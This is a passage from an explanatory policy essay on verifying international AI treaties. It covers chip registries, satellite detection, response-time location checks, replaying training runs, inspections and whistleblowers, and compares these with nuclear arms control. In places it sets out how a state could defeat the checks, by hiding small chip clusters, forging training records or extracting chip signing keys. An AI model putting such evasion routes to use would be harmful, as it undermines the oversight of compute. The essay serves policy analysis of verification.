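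The chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the world total at about 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think better tracing would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each.

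Satellites can find large clusters of AI chips. Ten thousand H100s use about 10 megawatts, and their cooling towers look odd on such a small building. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four of those. The test did not involve a government trying to hide anything. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that it could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Telling small clusters from ordinary buildings is much the same problem that seismologists faced in 1958, when they had to tell small explosions from earthquakes.

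A trusted server could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. However, anyone who extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies can defeat the check by having a different machine answer.

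*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats this method as feasible with existing technology and not invasive. Scher and Thiergart expected it to take two to four years. The assessments probably differ mainly because the export study is about enforcing trade rules, while Scher and Thiergart assume that a major government would spend billions of dollars to defeat the check.

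### Checking what the chips are doing

Knowing where 10,000 chips are does not show what they are being used for. In a year, those chips could complete about a dozen undeclared training runs at the threshold in the example.

Inspectors could check a reported training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and code. Inspectors would pick intervals at random, restart training from the saved copy at the beginning of each one, and see whether the result was close to the next saved copy. If the developer had faked 5 percent of the intervals, repeating 60 randomly chosen intervals would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of testing at least one fake. This assumes they can recognise a fake, and researchers have found ways to forge training records that take further tests to detect.

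This method requires the developer's code, data and model weights, which Scher and Thiergart say could be as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a small data centre that both sides trust. The inspecting side would supply and run the computers. The inspected side would control the room around them, including every cable and everyone who leaves, so that little more than a pass or fail result could get out.

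Repeating a declared run cannot reveal an undeclared one on the same chips. To detect one, inspectors would compare the total work the chips did with the total the operator reported. Security features inside the chips could record this work most precisely, but such features have a poor security record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and a competitor's technologies of this kind. If the features in today's chips prove unsafe, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

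Separate devices beside the chips avoid some of these problems, because inspectors can add them to existing equipment and both sides can examine their design. The most thorough devices would have to intercept all traffic between chips, which would require redesigning the surrounding hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording only the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. These records would provide evidence for later checks on declared chips, but the design does not address hidden ones.

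### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Verification could start before any of this hardware exists. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work suggests that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately, under rules like those of the START nuclear treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates site inspections as "currently deployable", but notes that they need a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

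Uppsala University (2026) compared the inspection clauses of past treaties and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other directly. All ten clauses that protected satellites and other national means of monitoring were in treaties between two states. An AI treaty with many members would probably need both remote monitoring by an international inspectorate and protection for national means of monitoring.

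Whistleblowers could report any kind of violation, including a hidden data centre. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people who knew of a violation had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 percent. With a secret team of 20, it would be about 18 percent. In practice, the chances are not independent, because a government that punishes informants frightens all of them. AI may also reduce the number of engineers a developer needs, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

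To protect informants, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet many employees in person, so that a meeting does not draw suspicion to anyone. Anonymous reporting and rewards could also help. Inspectors would have to keep to an agreed list of questions, or the programme would become a way to collect trade secrets.

### What exists and what is only designed

The times in this table are mostly Scher and Thiergart's rough estimates from November 2024. They assume that governments are committed to the work.

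| Method | What it would detect | What it would expose | State today | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical counts | Declared chips that have gone missing | Number and location of chips | Possible with existing tools | Under 1 year |
| Location by response time | Chips outside their approved region | Rough location | Designed; keys in current chips may not be safe from a state | 2–4 years |
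| Joint checks at data centre gates, with cameras | Chips that someone moves, adds or alters | Layout, deliveries, staff movements | Cameras are standard, joint control is not | Under 2 years |
| Secure processor in a tamper-proof box with the chip | Forbidden jobs, as they run | Little, if both sides trust the device | Designed | 2–3 years, with installation |
| Repeating reported training | False reports | Code, data and weights, unless a trusted site protects them | Research protocols | A few years |
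| Site inspections | Undeclared chips at the places visited | Anything else on the site | Long practice under other treaties | Almost none |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Secrets, if questions go too far | Precedents in other fields | Little |

The "few years" estimate for repeating reported training runs comes from *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford. It says that serious efforts could make rules for AI in data centres verifiable in that time. Their scheme needs new monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust.

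Some parts of a verification system have worked in practice, but only among willing partners and not against a hostile government trying to fake the result. The British AI institute, for example, ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit software group, in which security features in chips kept a model evaluation confidential. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could still be evaded until researchers solve a long list of problems, most of which were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices and an expected $2–10 million more in 2025, which is very little for equipment meant to withstand a major intelligence agency.

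### How far the nuclear comparison carries

Proposals for AI inspections often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit civilian nuclear plants. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why governments tolerated those visits and might not tolerate the same for AI. It compares 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which it calls "integration".

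Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Inspectors therefore have to go inside the plant. But armies and economies use nuclear technology for only a few purposes, so inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but they did not mention wider military risks.

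Anti-satellite weapons were difficult on both counts, because many ordinary spacecraft could serve as weapons and satellites supported much of the American military. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", and found that almost none of the technologies in it led to an agreement. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because inspectors would need to see the inner workings of systems that both the military and the economy depend on.

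Their conclusion about AI is a forecast from the theory. A rule on computing avoids part of the problem, because inspectors can check the size of a training run without knowing whether the model is for a bank or an air force. However, the rule would have to cover military runs too, because if governments exempted those, a cheating government would call its run military. Inspections could also still disclose secrets, since one data centre may serve hospitals, banks and the defence ministry. Whether AI belongs in the dead zone therefore depends a good deal on whether the confidential checking that Baker and colleagues describe can be made to work.

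Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess, because others can observe the effects of an action. But governments can then respond only after the damage is done.

### Four differences from earlier treaties

Private companies own many of the most advanced AI models and chips, whereas governments owned the missiles covered by Cold War treaties. In past negotiations, the chemical industry helped to design inspections and the drug industry helped to defeat them. AI developers are more like the drug companies, because an inspector could carry out their most valuable secret on a drive. Private ownership also makes it harder to tell whether a government was behind a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations by their own companies and treating a failure to report as a sign of complicity.

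AI also changes faster than the subjects of most treaties. The seismologists who prepared for the 1996 test ban had almost twenty years to agree on methods, but the threshold in the example above was out of date after two years. Negotiators would need a quick way to tighten the rules, like the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure.

Unlike a destroyed missile, a deleted AI model can be restored from a copy. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection, and nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. Biological weapons pose a similar problem, since a small culture can replace a destroyed stock. Checks on AI therefore have to work before or during training, or control the chips needed to run a model on a large scale.

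Other technologies also have both civilian and military uses. Navies and merchants both use ships, but the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors because a battleship's guns and armour were easy to recognise. AI seems to be as widely used as ships and, like a nuclear plant, hard to identify as civilian or military.

### Would Washington and Beijing accept the openness?

Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified even if governments needed them very soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology. But Scher and Thiergart assume that the major powers are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sceptics doubt that governments would grant inspectors that much access. The two sides therefore disagree less about engineering than about what governments would allow.

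Past behaviour supports the sceptics. The United States rejected visits to biological laboratories in 2001, partly to protect commercial and defence secrets, and it now accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. Khrushchev refused inspectors partly because they would have seen how weak his forces were. Beijing might similarly worry that a count would show how few advanced chips it had. Some proposals would require far more than a count. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses automatically screening everything that users type into AI systems on monitored chips and everything the systems produce. Either government seems unlikely to allow that for its own ministries.

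The objection is weaker against modest checks. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were, so there is a precedent for declaring large data centres and letting inspectors count the chips. Inspectors would then know which sites could carry out a large training run, but not whether they had done so. To find that out, governments would have to open their code to foreign inspectors or trust devices that nobody has yet tested against a state determined to cheat.

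Military AI would be even harder to check. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military operations concerns decisions inside a chain of command, and these cannot be checked by counting chips or measuring power use.

Governments could test some verification tools before negotiating a treaty. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes testing them through export controls, since officials already want to know whether chips have reached forbidden buyers. Such a test would show whether location checks survive real attempts at evasion. But Beijing may find it hard to accept a device as neutral if Washington first used it to keep chips out of China.
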